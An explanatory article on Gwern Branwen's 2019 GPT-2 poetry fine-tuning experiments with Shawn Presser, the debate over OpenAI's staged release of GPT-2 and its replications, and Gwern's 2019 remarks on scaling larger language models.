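# Gwern Branwen's GPT-2 experiments and 2019 forecasts about larger language models

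## GPT-2, its staged release and Gwern's comments on it

Gwern Branwen is an independent writer who publishes essays and experiments on machine learning, genetics, statistics and psychology at gwern.net. In 2019 Gwern retrained GPT-2, a language model from the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, to write English verse, working part of the time with the programmer Shawn Presser. Gwern also wrote about what much larger models of the same kind might do. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but held back the full version until November, so for most of that year Gwern, like nearly everyone else outside the company, had to work with smaller versions.

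### How GPT-2 works

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To write with it, a program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. OpenAI explained in its February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, that it had trained GPT-2 only to make such predictions, using 40GB of text from 8 million web pages. The pages came from links on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users, a rough filter for quality. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers in the network that are adjusted during training. OpenAI called it a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times as many parameters.

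GPT-2 reads and predicts text as a series of tokens. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, Gwern describes the encoding as between single characters and whole words: common words and word parts each get a token, and single letters have tokens too, so the model can still spell out anything. GPT-2 uses at most 1,024 tokens at a time, its context window, and any text before that has no effect on the next prediction.

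Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. OpenAI gave the example of a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write reviews for a given star rating and product category.

Training progress is measured by the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and the average is 2.53. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, here about 12.6, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12 or 13 equally likely tokens. In Gwern's first poetry run, the average loss was 3.62 after about an hour and eventually fell to about 1.95, which lowered the perplexity from about 37 to 7. These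 figures are hard to compare between datasets because, as Gwern points out, a file full of repetitive, easily predicted formatting gives a misleadingly low loss.

GPT-2 was new in February 2019 mostly for the quality of its text. It could continue a prompt for a page or more and roughly keep to its subject and style. OpenAI reported getting a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and much worse results on technical ones. It also listed failures such as repetition, sudden changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. The model could do some translation, summarising and question answering without training for those tasks, though well below the level of specialised systems. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, perplexity fell from the previous record of 99 to 8.6. Accuracy improved much less, from 59% to 63%, while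 people score above 95%.

### The staged release

OpenAI published the four sizes in rising order. Gwern's names for the two smallest follow parameter counts that OpenAI later corrected.

| Release in 2019 | Gwern's name | Corrected parameter count | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-2-117M | 124 million | 8% |
| May | GPT-2-345M | 355 million | 23% |
| August | GPT-2-774M | 774 million | 50% |
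| November | GPT-2-1.5b | 1,558 million | 100% |

In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest GPT-2 model. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the larger models' weights (their trained parameters). It said it would discuss its strategy again in six months, but did not promise to release the larger models in stages. In May, it adopted the term "staged release" and began sharing the two largest models privately with research partners.

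OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It admitted to being "not sure that it is the right decision today" and called the decision an experiment. It knew that other laboratories could build the same model, but it wanted to keep the number of groups able to do so small for a while and give researchers time to work out norms for publishing. In May it argued that the 345M model carried less risk than the full one, and that many groups could already train something similar.

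When OpenAI released the 774M model in August, it reported research by its partners Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. They had shown people news stories by GPT-2, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better samples first, which weakens the evidence. The Cornell researchers then repeated the work with an automatic pipeline instead of hand-picking. OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, gave the resulting credibility scores out of ten as 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for 774M and 6.91 for 1.5B. OpenAI counted the small increase from 774M to 1.5B in favour of releasing the full model.

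OpenAI found little misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's full account of the process, describes its monitoring of websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misuse, but most of them had little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI found no working code for spam or phishing. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring had limits, since a government or a skilled criminal group would not plan its work on a public forum. Another partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that misuse was at least possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

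OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy in a test where half the samples were synthetic. The proportion would be very different on a real platform. If one post in a hundred is synthetic and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, then among 10,000 posts it catches 95 synthetic ones and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so about five flags in six are false. OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

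### The dispute over the decision

The first objection was that GPT-2 was hype. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic researchers in the field had reacted largely with scorn, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to get into the news. Howard agreed that there was no real leap in method, but he thought the critics were missing the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hard part and lay people who saw the samples were stunned.

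Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered the same charge in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* by pointing to the drop in perplexity on LAMBADA. He accepted that most of the gain came from more data and computing power, but thought this worth knowing in itself because performance did not seem to be levelling off. Both sides essentially agreed that GPT-2 was an existing method made bigger, and differed over whether that was interesting. The charge about motive is harder to settle. OpenAI got the publicity, but it also spent nine months on partnerships, monitoring and detection research, which suggests that the staged release was more than a stunt.

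Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a more careful case against withholding in his article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He separated destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, where society has to restrict access, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. His example was Photoshop, which lets anyone fake a photograph but has done only modest harm because everyone knows this. He argued that withholding models slows research, makes results harder to check and might lead other laboratories to become less open too. Zhang also judged the text too incoherent for direct misuse, noting that the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. At first he also thought the unselected samples were much worse than the chosen ones, but he had looked at the wrong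 file, and he corrected the article after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

Zelikman, replying directly, worried mainly about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When someone flooded the US communications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording exposed the campaign. A language model could word each comment differently at almost no cost. Knowing that such tools exist does not help readers much, because they still cannot tell which commenters are people. People also communicate far more through writing than through photographs. This seems a good answer to the Photoshop comparison, but a weaker argument that withholding one model would help. Zelikman expected a copy online within months, and conceded that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain, could build their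 own.

Howard had guessed from the size of the earlier GPT that training the full model would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding the model therefore gave a couple of months' warning. He valued that warning, comparing a sudden release to a zero-day attack, which exploits a software flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. But withholding the model would not stop a foreign government, and it would deny access to smaller groups who might build defences. On whether OpenAI should release the model, he concluded, "Frankly, I don't know."

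Opinion was still split in August, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had done little good in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release on similar grounds, saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) quotes Clark, looking back that year, on how one can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong. By then, Willison noted, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20.

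### The replications

Two attempts by students tested how much the delay could achieve. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, used free computing from Google, about 200 hours of work and €600–800 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Leahy announced that it would go public on 1 July 2019 and invited people to argue against the plan. A LessWrong post, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which shares its title with Leahy's second essay, quotes Leahy's account of what followed. Leahy kept to the plan after an hour's conversation with Clark, Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, but dropped it after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument that persuaded Leahy had little to do with GPT-2. It was that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns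 before then. Withholding the model was largely symbolic, as Leahy agreed, because it had turned out weaker than even the smallest version that OpenAI had released.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling, did publish their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, soon after OpenAI's August release. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. They had adapted the code of Grover, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They argued for publishing on the grounds that if two newcomers could do this, many others could, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models. Howard's estimate of the price had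 been about right, but a public copy took roughly six months to appear, longer than the couple of months he had expected. In its August announcement, OpenAI had said that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model.

### Gwern's comments on the release

Gwern wrote about the release mainly as someone trying to use the model. On the poetry page, Gwern says that various people's early GPT-2 poems involved no fine-tuning because OpenAI had supplied no code for it and "declined to provide any when asked." A programmer known as nshepperd wrote the fine-tuning code that Gwern's poetry runs depended on.

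Gwern also names the small models as a limit on the quality of the poems. OpenAI's release schedule was one reason for using them, and hardware was another. Consumer graphics cards could just barely train the 355M and 774M models. Gokaslan and Cohen's model, which Gwern rated perhaps slightly below OpenAI's own, would run on a desktop but could not be trained on one. The official 1.5b model came out in November, too late for most of the experiments, and it did not fit on Gwern's cards either. On the replications, Gwern repeats OpenAI's figure of more than five groups and lists models that matched or surpassed GPT-2, including Grover, Nvidia's MegatronLM and Google's T5. Gwern describes Leahy's model as substantially worse.

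In the newsletter *February 2019 News*, from the month of the announcement, Gwern (2019) also put the raw computing cost of GPT-2 at about $43,000, then immediately asked what a larger version would be like. Gwern did not say there whether OpenAI was right to hold the model back. No explicit judgement by Gwern from 2019, for or against that decision, has turned up, and the remark about the missing code does not amount to one.

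## The poetry experiments and what they showed

Gwern had been generating text with neural networks since 2015, using an older kind called a char-RNN that works one character at a time. Poetry let Gwern compare GPT-2 with those earlier results. The released GPT-2 could already continue a famous poem. But verse had made up only a tiny share of its training text, and a poem begun from a single line easily drifted into prose. Gwern hoped that fine-tuning on a large body of poetry would fix both problems.

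The runs lasted from about March to December 2019. In the table, a step is one update to the model's parameters after it processes a small batch of text, and a GPU-hour is one graphics card running for one hour.

| 2019 | Model | Text | Training | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 117M | Gutenberg poetry, 117MB | 519,407 steps, 72 GPU-hours | about 2 |
| March | 117M | The same, with book numbers | 224,474 further steps, 31 GPU-hours | about 1.6 |
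| May | 345M | Gutenberg poetry | 815,326 steps, about 7 days on one card | 1.915 |
| After May | 345M | *Tao Te Ching*, translations of the first verse | about 6 GPU-hours | about 1.8 |
| After May | 345M | *Tao Te Ching*, all chapters | about 24 GPU-hours | about 2.10 |
| October | 117M | Gutenberg poetry with stanza breaks | about 30,000 steps | about 1.73 |
| October | 117M | Poetry Foundation poems, 20MB | about 10,000 steps | about 0.60 |
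| October | 117M | Both October collections | about 20,000 steps | 1.61 |
| December | 1.5b | Both October collections | roughly 100 Google processors at the peak | under 0.6 |

### The first two runs

The training text came from the programmer and poet Allison Parrish, who had extracted about three million lines of verse from hundreds of old books on Project Gutenberg. It included almost nothing written after the 1920s, left out authors' names, and ran one poem into the next, with some prefaces and footnotes mixed in. Gwern trained GPT-2 on it as one continuous stream. After a night of training, the loss stuck at about 2.5, and Gwern had to lower the learning rate twice to reduce it further.

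Almost all the learning happened in the first 16 of the 72 hours. Gwern concluded that the model was underfitting, meaning it was too small to absorb everything in the corpus. A rough calculation supports this. The run processed about a billion tokens, at two full context windows per step. The corpus has 22 million words, or perhaps 30 million tokens, so training covered the same poems more than thirty times, yet the loss stayed near 2.

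For the second run, Gwern continued training the same model on a version of the corpus with a book number at the start of every line. The opening lines of a long poem eventually drop out of GPT-2's context window, but a number repeated on every line stays in it. If the model associates the number 16452 with translations of Homer, it can keep producing Homeric verse long after the first lines have gone. The number works as a crude memory, though it takes up some of the window. Gwern could also use the numbers to gain some control over style, by giving the model a passage of Pope, seeing which number it produced, and putting that number in the real prompt. This worked for some long passages but mostly failed for single opening lines.

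The fall in loss from about 2 to 1.6 may not mean the second model was better at verse. A line in the corpus averages seven words. If the number and its separator make up a fifth of the tokens and the model predicts them almost perfectly, a loss of 2 on the words alone becomes an average of 1.6. Gwern describes a similar case in which two people fine-tuned GPT-2-117M on logs of the same chat channel and got losses of 1.95 and 2.3. The whole difference came from timestamps in one set of logs. Gwern did judge the numbered version's poems better, but based that judgment on reading them.

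One training sample from this run rhymed suspiciously well. Its first twelve lines were Thomas Gray's *Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard*, nearly word for word. The sample then departed from Gray's text and continued about the moon, using phrases such as "some mirage" that appear nowhere in the corpus. Another sample reproduced 87 lines of Shelley's "To a Skylark". Both poems are famous and appeared many times in the corpus, Gray's eight times and Shelley's about a dozen. Gwern took the original continuation of Gray as a sign that the model could do more than copy, although nobody checked all the samples for borrowed lines.

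### Rhyme and metre

The poems changed Scott Alexander's mind about whether GPT-2 could learn metre. In *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, he recalled testing the released GPT-2 and failing to get rhyme or metre from it. He had thought this was a fundamental limit because he had assumed that a program that has never heard speech could not work out rhythm from strings of letters. "I was wrong; it just didn't have enough training data," he wrote. His main evidence was an eleven-line passage about the Trojan War, which he scanned as perfect iambic pentameter. He also admired the line "Fairy, and wild, and fair, and whole", though he thought its quality must be a coincidence.

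The model that managed this had the same number of parameters as the one that had failed. Training on more text of the right kind removed a limit that had looked fundamental, so it had more to do with data than with model size.

The model was less reliable at rhyme. Pope's verse rhymes in pairs, and in Gwern's imitations of it the first pair usually worked. One rhymes "A seraph trembles at the specious glove" with "faithless love". A few lines later the metre broke down, followed by the grammar and spelling. Gwern blamed the corpus, where Pope's poems came with scholarly introductions and notes that the model had learned to predict. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Alexander had seen the same decay in the version without poetry training. A reader of his blog suggested that errors compound because a slightly wrong line becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes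 the next line worse. Gwern also did not know whether the model had memorised pairs such as "state" and "fate" or had inferred how words sound from the contexts in which they appear.

Alexander included a passage of Tennyson's "Ulysses" among the machine's poems as a placebo, and revealed it afterwards. The first person to comment had taken it for the machine's work. Alexander admitted that if he hadn't known the source, he would have skimmed the passage and assumed it contained several mistakes. This was the closest anyone came to a blind test of the 2019 poems, and it gives little reason to trust readers' judgements. If expecting a machine's mistakes can make readers see them in Tennyson, looking for hidden merit can presumably make them see it in nonsense.

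### The 345M model and a better corpus

Gwern's graphics card had 11GB of memory, which was barely enough for the smallest model. To fit the 345M version, nshepperd added gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results during training and recalculates them when needed. Even then, the card had only enough memory to train part of the network. Near the end, Gwern switched to a simpler training algorithm that used less memory, which allowed the whole network to be trained and lowered the loss by about 0.01.

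The 345M model's final validation loss was 1.915. Gwern compared this with the first run's loss of about 2 and called the larger model about 5% better, but had expected more. The comparison may be unfair, because the printed samples from the 345M run have book numbers on their lines. This suggests that Gwern used the numbered corpus, on which the smallest model had reached 1.6. That figure is a training average, however, so it isn't directly comparable with 1.915 either. The case for the 345M model therefore rests on Gwern's reading of its poems. Gwern found them noticeably more coherent and thought it easier to pick out passages that could stand as poems, especially among the imitations of classical epics and Dante.

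In October, Shawn Presser improved the corpus by writing a script for a version with numbered lines. Wherever the numbering had a gap, the script guessed that a new stanza or poem began and inserted a blank line. It also marked the end of each book. GPT-2 could now learn from many separate pieces of verse instead of book-length streams. Gwern retrained the smallest model on the result, reached a loss of about 1.73, and thought the poems were competitive with those of the 345M model. If that is right, better formatting had made up for having about a third as many parameters.

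Gwern then found a collection of mostly modern poems that someone had copied from the Poetry Foundation's website, with titles, authors and subject tags. The loss fell to 0.60 on this collection, far lower than Gwern expected. Gwern explained that modern poetry is so close to prose that it is easy for GPT-2 to predict, "which doesn't strike me as a compliment." Predictable formatting could also have lowered the loss, as could memorisation, since the collection was only 20MB. The run included no test to distinguish these explanations.

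Training on both collections together gave a loss of 1.61. The Gutenberg text was about six times larger, so if the combined model did as well on each part as the separate models had, its average loss should have been

(6 × 1.73 + 1 × 0.60) ÷ 7 = 1.57.

Gwern calculated about 1.55 using rounded figures. The actual result was only slightly worse, so a single small model could handle both old and modern verse with little drop in performance on either. Adding the modern poems lowered the average from 1.73 to 1.61 even though the model had not improved on the older ones.

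### Presser's swarm

In one attempt to fit GPT-2-1.5b onto Gwern's cards, Presser and Gwern stored its parameters at lower precision. A number in the code became too large for the format, and the model printed only exclamation marks. Next they tried TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks, which have far more memory. The free ones on Google's Colab service kept freezing, at one point every half hour. TPUs they rented directly were faster but still froze. The pair then applied to a Google research programme and within three hours had a month's use of about a hundred TPUs.

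When many processors train a model together, each one usually works on its own batch of text, sends its results to a central machine and waits for an updated model. With a model of several gigabytes, copying would have taken most of the time, and one frozen TPU could have held up all the others.

In Presser's "swarm", the TPUs did not wait for one another. Each trained its own copy of the model and constantly exchanged small slices of it with the central machine. After enough exchanges, each TPU had sent and received the equivalent of a whole model. Every TPU was therefore working from a partly outdated copy, but the training method tolerates that much error, and a frozen TPU no longer stopped the rest. Restarts remained a problem because they wiped the running averages that the training algorithm relied on. After each restart, the loss jumped and took hours to recover.

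By 11 December the loss was about 2.15. Two days later Presser and Gwern enlarged the swarm to about 95 TPUs and switched to Adam, a better training algorithm. About a day after that, the loss had reached 1.61, matching the small model's best on the same text. On 18 December it fell below 0.6. Google's credits covered most of the computing, and Gwern paid about $520 for cloud services over November and December, including some for other experiments.

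Gwern had expected blatant copying to begin at a loss of around 1.2, and searched for the samples' opening lines, titles and authors as the loss fell, but found little. Gwern still thought that prompting the model with famous lines would almost certainly have produced copies. The poems then got worse while the loss kept improving, so the best poems did not come from the version with the lowest loss in the table. Gwern put the decline down to some form of overfitting. The pair stopped on about 20 December and settled on the version saved at iteration 500,522.

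### Loss and quality

An earlier stage of the same run had shown the gap between loss and quality more clearly. At a loss of about 2.6, Presser and Gwern moved the model to a single GPU to compare speeds, and the test happened to print samples. In one, the speaker breaks off to discuss the poem itself: "This is not the way for my poem / To end, I know". Gwern thought these samples were perhaps better than those of the smallest model at a loss of 1.6. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 13 and 5, meaning the larger model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among about 13 equally likely options, compared with about 5 for the smallest.

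Gwern's explanation is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which depend on local matters such as spelling, punctuation and small grammatical words. A small model learns these quickly and achieves a low loss. It is much worse at keeping to a theme over many lines, but this raises its loss only slightly because few tokens depend on the theme. Readers, however, overlook an odd preposition and notice at once when a poem drifts from its subject. GPT-2-1.5b started out with better long-range coherence from its original training, so its poems could read well before it had learned the details of old-fashioned verse.

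Gwern did not test this hypothesis. It rests on the project's best comparison of model sizes, since both models had trained on the same combined corpus, but Gwern chose the samples and knew which model had generated them. The pattern also varied, since late in the first run Gwern thought the poems were still improving even though the loss had stopped changing.

The loss fell from 1.61 with the smallest model to under 0.6 with GPT-2-1.5b, but Gwern doubted that the larger model was really three times better. Gwern suspected that the smallest model would also have gone below 1.6 with a similar amount of computation, so that "the actual benefit from scaling up GPT-2 is smaller". Nobody ran that experiment. The first run is some evidence against this, because 56 extra hours of training had not visibly reduced the small model's loss. However, that run used one card and tiny batches, and a hundred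 TPUs with a better algorithm might have reduced the loss further. Gwern also noted from OpenAI's paper that the original GPT-2 models were undertrained, so some of the fine-tuning may simply have continued OpenAI's unfinished training. The model's size, the text, the training algorithm and the amount of computation all changed between March and December, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

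A loss measured on held-out text, which the model never trains on, would have distinguished learning from memorising. Gwern reports a "validation loss" for the 345M poetry run and the *Tao Te Ching* runs, but does not say whether the text for it was kept out of training. nshepperd had added the measure to get a steadier reading than the training loss, which jumped about from step to step. Late in the 345M run, the validation loss was 1.93, close to training averages of 1.85 to 1.90. This is reassuring only if the validation text was held out. For the 117M and 1.5b poetry models, Gwern gives only training losses.

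Gwern was almost the only judge of the poems. For the numbered model, Gwern picked about ten of the first hundred samples and described them as roughly the top tenth. For the 1.5b model at a loss of 1.6, Gwern read about 5% of a large file and chose from that. Gwern also published the unselected samples, so anyone could check how typical the good ones were. Some of Gwern's verdicts were unfavourable. When asked to continue Allen Ginsberg's "Howl", the fine-tuned model did far worse than the original GPT-2, apparently because training on so much old verse had displaced what it had learned about modern free verse. The broadest claims were that GPT-2 wrote much better verse than the char-RNNs and that the 1.5b model's poems were substantially better still. The published samples make both claims plausible, but no one measured either difference.

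### Preference learning and chess

Gwern thought the underlying fault was the training goal. Predicting the next word of existing poems is a different task from writing good ones, just as predicting a human Go player's next move is different from playing Go well. Preference learning would train the model on readers' choices between pairs of poems. Gwern was already experimenting with it in October, so that month's runs used the smallest model. Gwern intended to use the combined model as the starting point for preference learning. In January 2020, the two were also working on a GPT-2-1.5b model trained on written records of chess games. Gwern's account of the poetry work gives no results from either trial, so neither helps to settle how far GPT-2's faults came from its size rather than the way it was trained.

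## What Gwern wrote in 2019 about larger models

In 2019, Gwern commented on larger models in the February newsletter, the poetry page and a review of the year, but never gathered these remarks into a single forecast.

In the newsletter, the most securely dated source, Gwern noted that OpenAI had not even fully trained GPT-2 and "could afford to scale it 100×" for less than the cost of OpenAI Five, its program for playing the video game Dota 2. At Gwern's figure of $43,000 for the original model, a hundred times the computation would cost about $4.3 million. That would pay for a hundred times as many parameters only if the amount of training text stayed the same, because the cost rises with both. Gwern did not specify whether "100×" referred to computation or parameters. Gwern ended the passage by asking, "If GPT-2 is this good now, what does it look like scaled further?"

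### Dating the poetry page

The longest discussion is in the "Improvements" part of the poetry page, which Gwern kept editing for years. *March 2019 News* (2019), another Gwern newsletter, lists the poetry write-up as new, so a first version existed by about the end of that month. The write-up began as a section of an older page on char-RNNs, and Gwern linked to that section in a comment on *This Waifu Does Not Exist*, a discussion of Gwern's gallery of machine-made anime portraits. At the time, the section's heading used the name "GPT-2-small" for the model. No 2019 copy of the page has turned up, so individual sentences can be dated only from clues inside them.

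Gwern must have written the sentence that calls GPT-2-1.5b "unreleased" before November 2019. The next sentence describes how much better the 1.5b poems turned out, so it must have been written after the runs that produced them. The comparisons with GPT-3 date from May 2020 or later. Gwern ends the list by describing the smallest GPT-2 as far from the state of the art "as of February 2019", which suggests that this description comes from the first version.

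The passage about giant successors is harder to date. It cites a remark from February 2019, and its names for future models, "GPT-2-huge" and "GPT-2-enormous", fit the period when Gwern still wrote "GPT-2-small". Gwern later added a note that GPT-3 had confirmed "these projections". He most likely wrote the passage in March 2019, but he could have written it later, before GPT-3.

### Bigger models

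Gwern argued that the four sizes of GPT-2 did not "appear to reach any natural limit" at 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's samples from the largest model were much better than those from the smallest, and image-recognition networks had continued to benefit from training on billions of images. Gwern therefore thought that models could grow "much further before hitting zero marginal gains". This claim is modest because gains can shrink a great deal before they reach zero.

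It also rests on a narrow range of sizes. The largest of the four GPT-2 models had about 12.6 times as many parameters as the smallest. On a logarithmic scale, a further thousandfold increase would be almost three times as large as that range. Gwern also questioned in December how much size alone had improved the poems, which is another reason for caution.

Gwern discussed such large models because OpenAI was talking about them. Gwern reports that Greg Brockman, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in February 2019 that it intended to keep scaling up GPT-2, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times. In an interview soon after the GPT-2 announcement, Brockman spoke of going 10, 100 and 1,000 times bigger and said OpenAI didn't know what it would get.

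Gwern wrote that the leap in quality from the smallest model's poems to those of a "GPT-2-enormous", a thousand times bigger, "would be staggering". It is unclear which model it would be a thousand times bigger than. It would have 124 billion parameters if Gwern was counting from the smallest model, about 1.6 trillion if from the full GPT-2, and more if from "GPT-2-huge". Because the comparison starts with the smallest model's poems, the leap includes whatever improvement the full GPT-2 had already brought.

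### Memory, data, search and training

Size was the first item on a list of improvements that Gwern would "expect to deliver substantial gains". Gwern called the small context window "the most painful limit". In a standard Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, every token can draw on every earlier token in the window, so doubling the window roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. Gwern suggested making these comparisons with less computation, adding an external memory, or using recurrence, which carries information forward from one stretch of text to the next. Gwern had already mentioned "limited recurrency" in the February newsletter. As evidence, Gwern cited the second poetry run, where repeating a book number on every line had helped, and expected a real memory to help much more.

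Gwern also wanted more modern and foreign verse than the Gutenberg corpus offered, and proposed training a network to recognise poetry and using it to search Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Gwern thought a large enough GPT-2 might also learn many languages at once, since translation networks improve when they learn many languages together.

Search would address a different weakness, which is that GPT-2 can't go back and change a word it has already written. A tree search would follow several possible continuations, drop the bad ones and return to an earlier line when a poem went wrong. There was already evidence that this might be difficult. Beam search, a simple method that keeps the few most probable continuations, made GPT-2's writing worse, and wider searches did more damage. Gwern saw the challenge as finding a search that avoids endless repetition. The most probable poem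 is evidently not the best one, so the method probably also needs some way of judging quality. The passage mentions MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in November 2019, so at least part of it dates from then or later.

Gwern proposed using preference learning to improve GPT-2's poems. In his plan, a second network, the critic, learns to predict readers' choices between poems, and GPT-2 is trained to write poems that the critic scores highly. Once GPT-2 stops improving, people compare a new batch, the critic learns to detect the remaining faults, and the cycle repeats. Gwern thought that after many cycles this "should generate excellent poems" and suggested a website where visitors could supply rankings around the clock. Because GPT-2 is trained on the critic's scores, any poems the critic overrated would become more common until people compared the next batch.

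Gwern ended the list by saying that, with hardware and research advancing so quickly, it would be exciting to see what poetry could be generated "given another 4 years!" This is the only time span in these statements. Gwern's first char-RNN experiments were about four years earlier, so another four years would run to early 2023.

### The strong connectionist thesis

Gwern's claims became much broader in *2019 News*, a review of the year. Gwern mentions that the Chinese gene-editing scientist He Jiankui had gone to prison. The Chinese authorities announced the sentence on 30 December, so Gwern finished at least that part then or later.

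"The theme of 2019 was scaling", Gwern wrote, meaning larger models, more computation, more data and more tasks. Every year it looked more as if the "strong connectionist thesis" was correct. Connectionism is the approach to AI that relies on networks of simple connected units, which learn by adjusting their connections, in place of rules written by people. Gwern packed the strong version into one long sentence, which combines several claims:

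- **Simple parts are enough.** Humans are the precedent, since evolution produced general intelligence from large numbers of neurons without a designer. An artificial network could likewise reach it with an "extremely large number of relatively simple units".
- **The whole network trains together.** In end-to-end training, error or reward signals adjust every part of the network at once. Engineers don't build separate modules for grammar, vision or logic and join them up.
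- **Training is long and varied.** The tasks are multimodal, meaning that they involve several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. A network can master a single task with a narrow trick, but tricks of that kind are less use across thousands of different tasks.
- **The network learns how to learn.** Under this pressure it develops its own methods for generalising and reasoning, and it can take on a new task from a few examples or none. It also develops internal signals of progress that stand in for a distant final reward.
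- **Nothing else is essential.** Reaching general intelligence does not require extensive hand-engineering, special modules for symbolic reasoning or a new type of computer.

A larger GPT-2 would not by itself satisfy this description. GPT-2 learned from text alone and was rewarded only for predicting the next token. Better text from a bigger model would support the claim that scale helps but leave most of the thesis untested. The part about learning from a few examples was the closest to a prediction about language models, but the 2020 essay *Scaling hypothesis* shows that Gwern was still surprised when GPT-3 did this.

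The evidence Gwern cited was uneven. GPT-2 was the best example, because it was mostly an existing model made larger. StyleGAN, Nvidia's image generator, owed much of its quality to a new design, so it is weaker evidence for the benefits of size. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II after an enormous amount of play, but its designers also organised the training as a league in which different networks had to specialise or beat particular opponents. MuZero mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules, which supports replacing human knowledge with learning, but people built in its look-ahead search.

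Gwern also pointed to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that the Alberta computer scientist Richard Sutton published online on 13 March 2019. Neuron Makers' *The Bitter Lesson* quotes its opening claim that, based on 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" work best. Gwern called it the year's most discussed editorial on deep learning. It started a lively argument over brute-force computing and human ingenuity, which Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson* summarised within weeks. Sutton argues from history that researchers keep building in their own knowledge, which helps for a while, until a more general method with more computing power overtakes them. This is a reason to expect the pattern to continue, but it can't show how far any particular method will go.

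*Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, an undated draft credited to Gwern and meant for part of the same review, tries to explain why so few people had seen this coming. It argues that when computers are weak and data is scarce, methods with built-in human knowledge perform better, so general methods look useless and attract little money. Researchers can't show that general methods would do better at a larger scale until they can afford to run them at that scale. This is a plausible account of why neural networks were neglected for decades. It also makes the thesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a network that fails is still too small.

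### The case against scaling

Many people who had seen the same results expected the approach to stop producing improvements. Even an admiring end-of-decade article, The Next Web's *The heart of tech*, includes the remark that human-level AI will clearly need "more than just deep learning". The best-known critic was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had argued since 2001 that neural networks needed more built-in structure. In September 2019, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published the essay *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* The forum thread *Deep Learning is Neither* (2019) quotes their call for an "entirely new approach".

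They could reasonably argue that a model that only predicts text can improve by learning which words go together, without forming a stable picture of the situation the words describe. GPT-2's fluent sentences about impossible things, such as fires under water and four-horned unicorns, look like this kind of failure. Training on more text would make such mistakes rarer, but a model without that picture would still fail in unfamiliar cases, and nobody could predict which ones. GPT-2's LAMBADA results gave this argument some support, because its perplexity had improved far more than its accuracy.

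The successes in games do not answer this objection, because a game has a clear score and a program can play it millions of times at no risk. Most real-world tasks have neither advantage. Self-driving cars are an awkward case for Gwern, who called them "a bitter mystery" in his own review after a year with little meaningful news about them.

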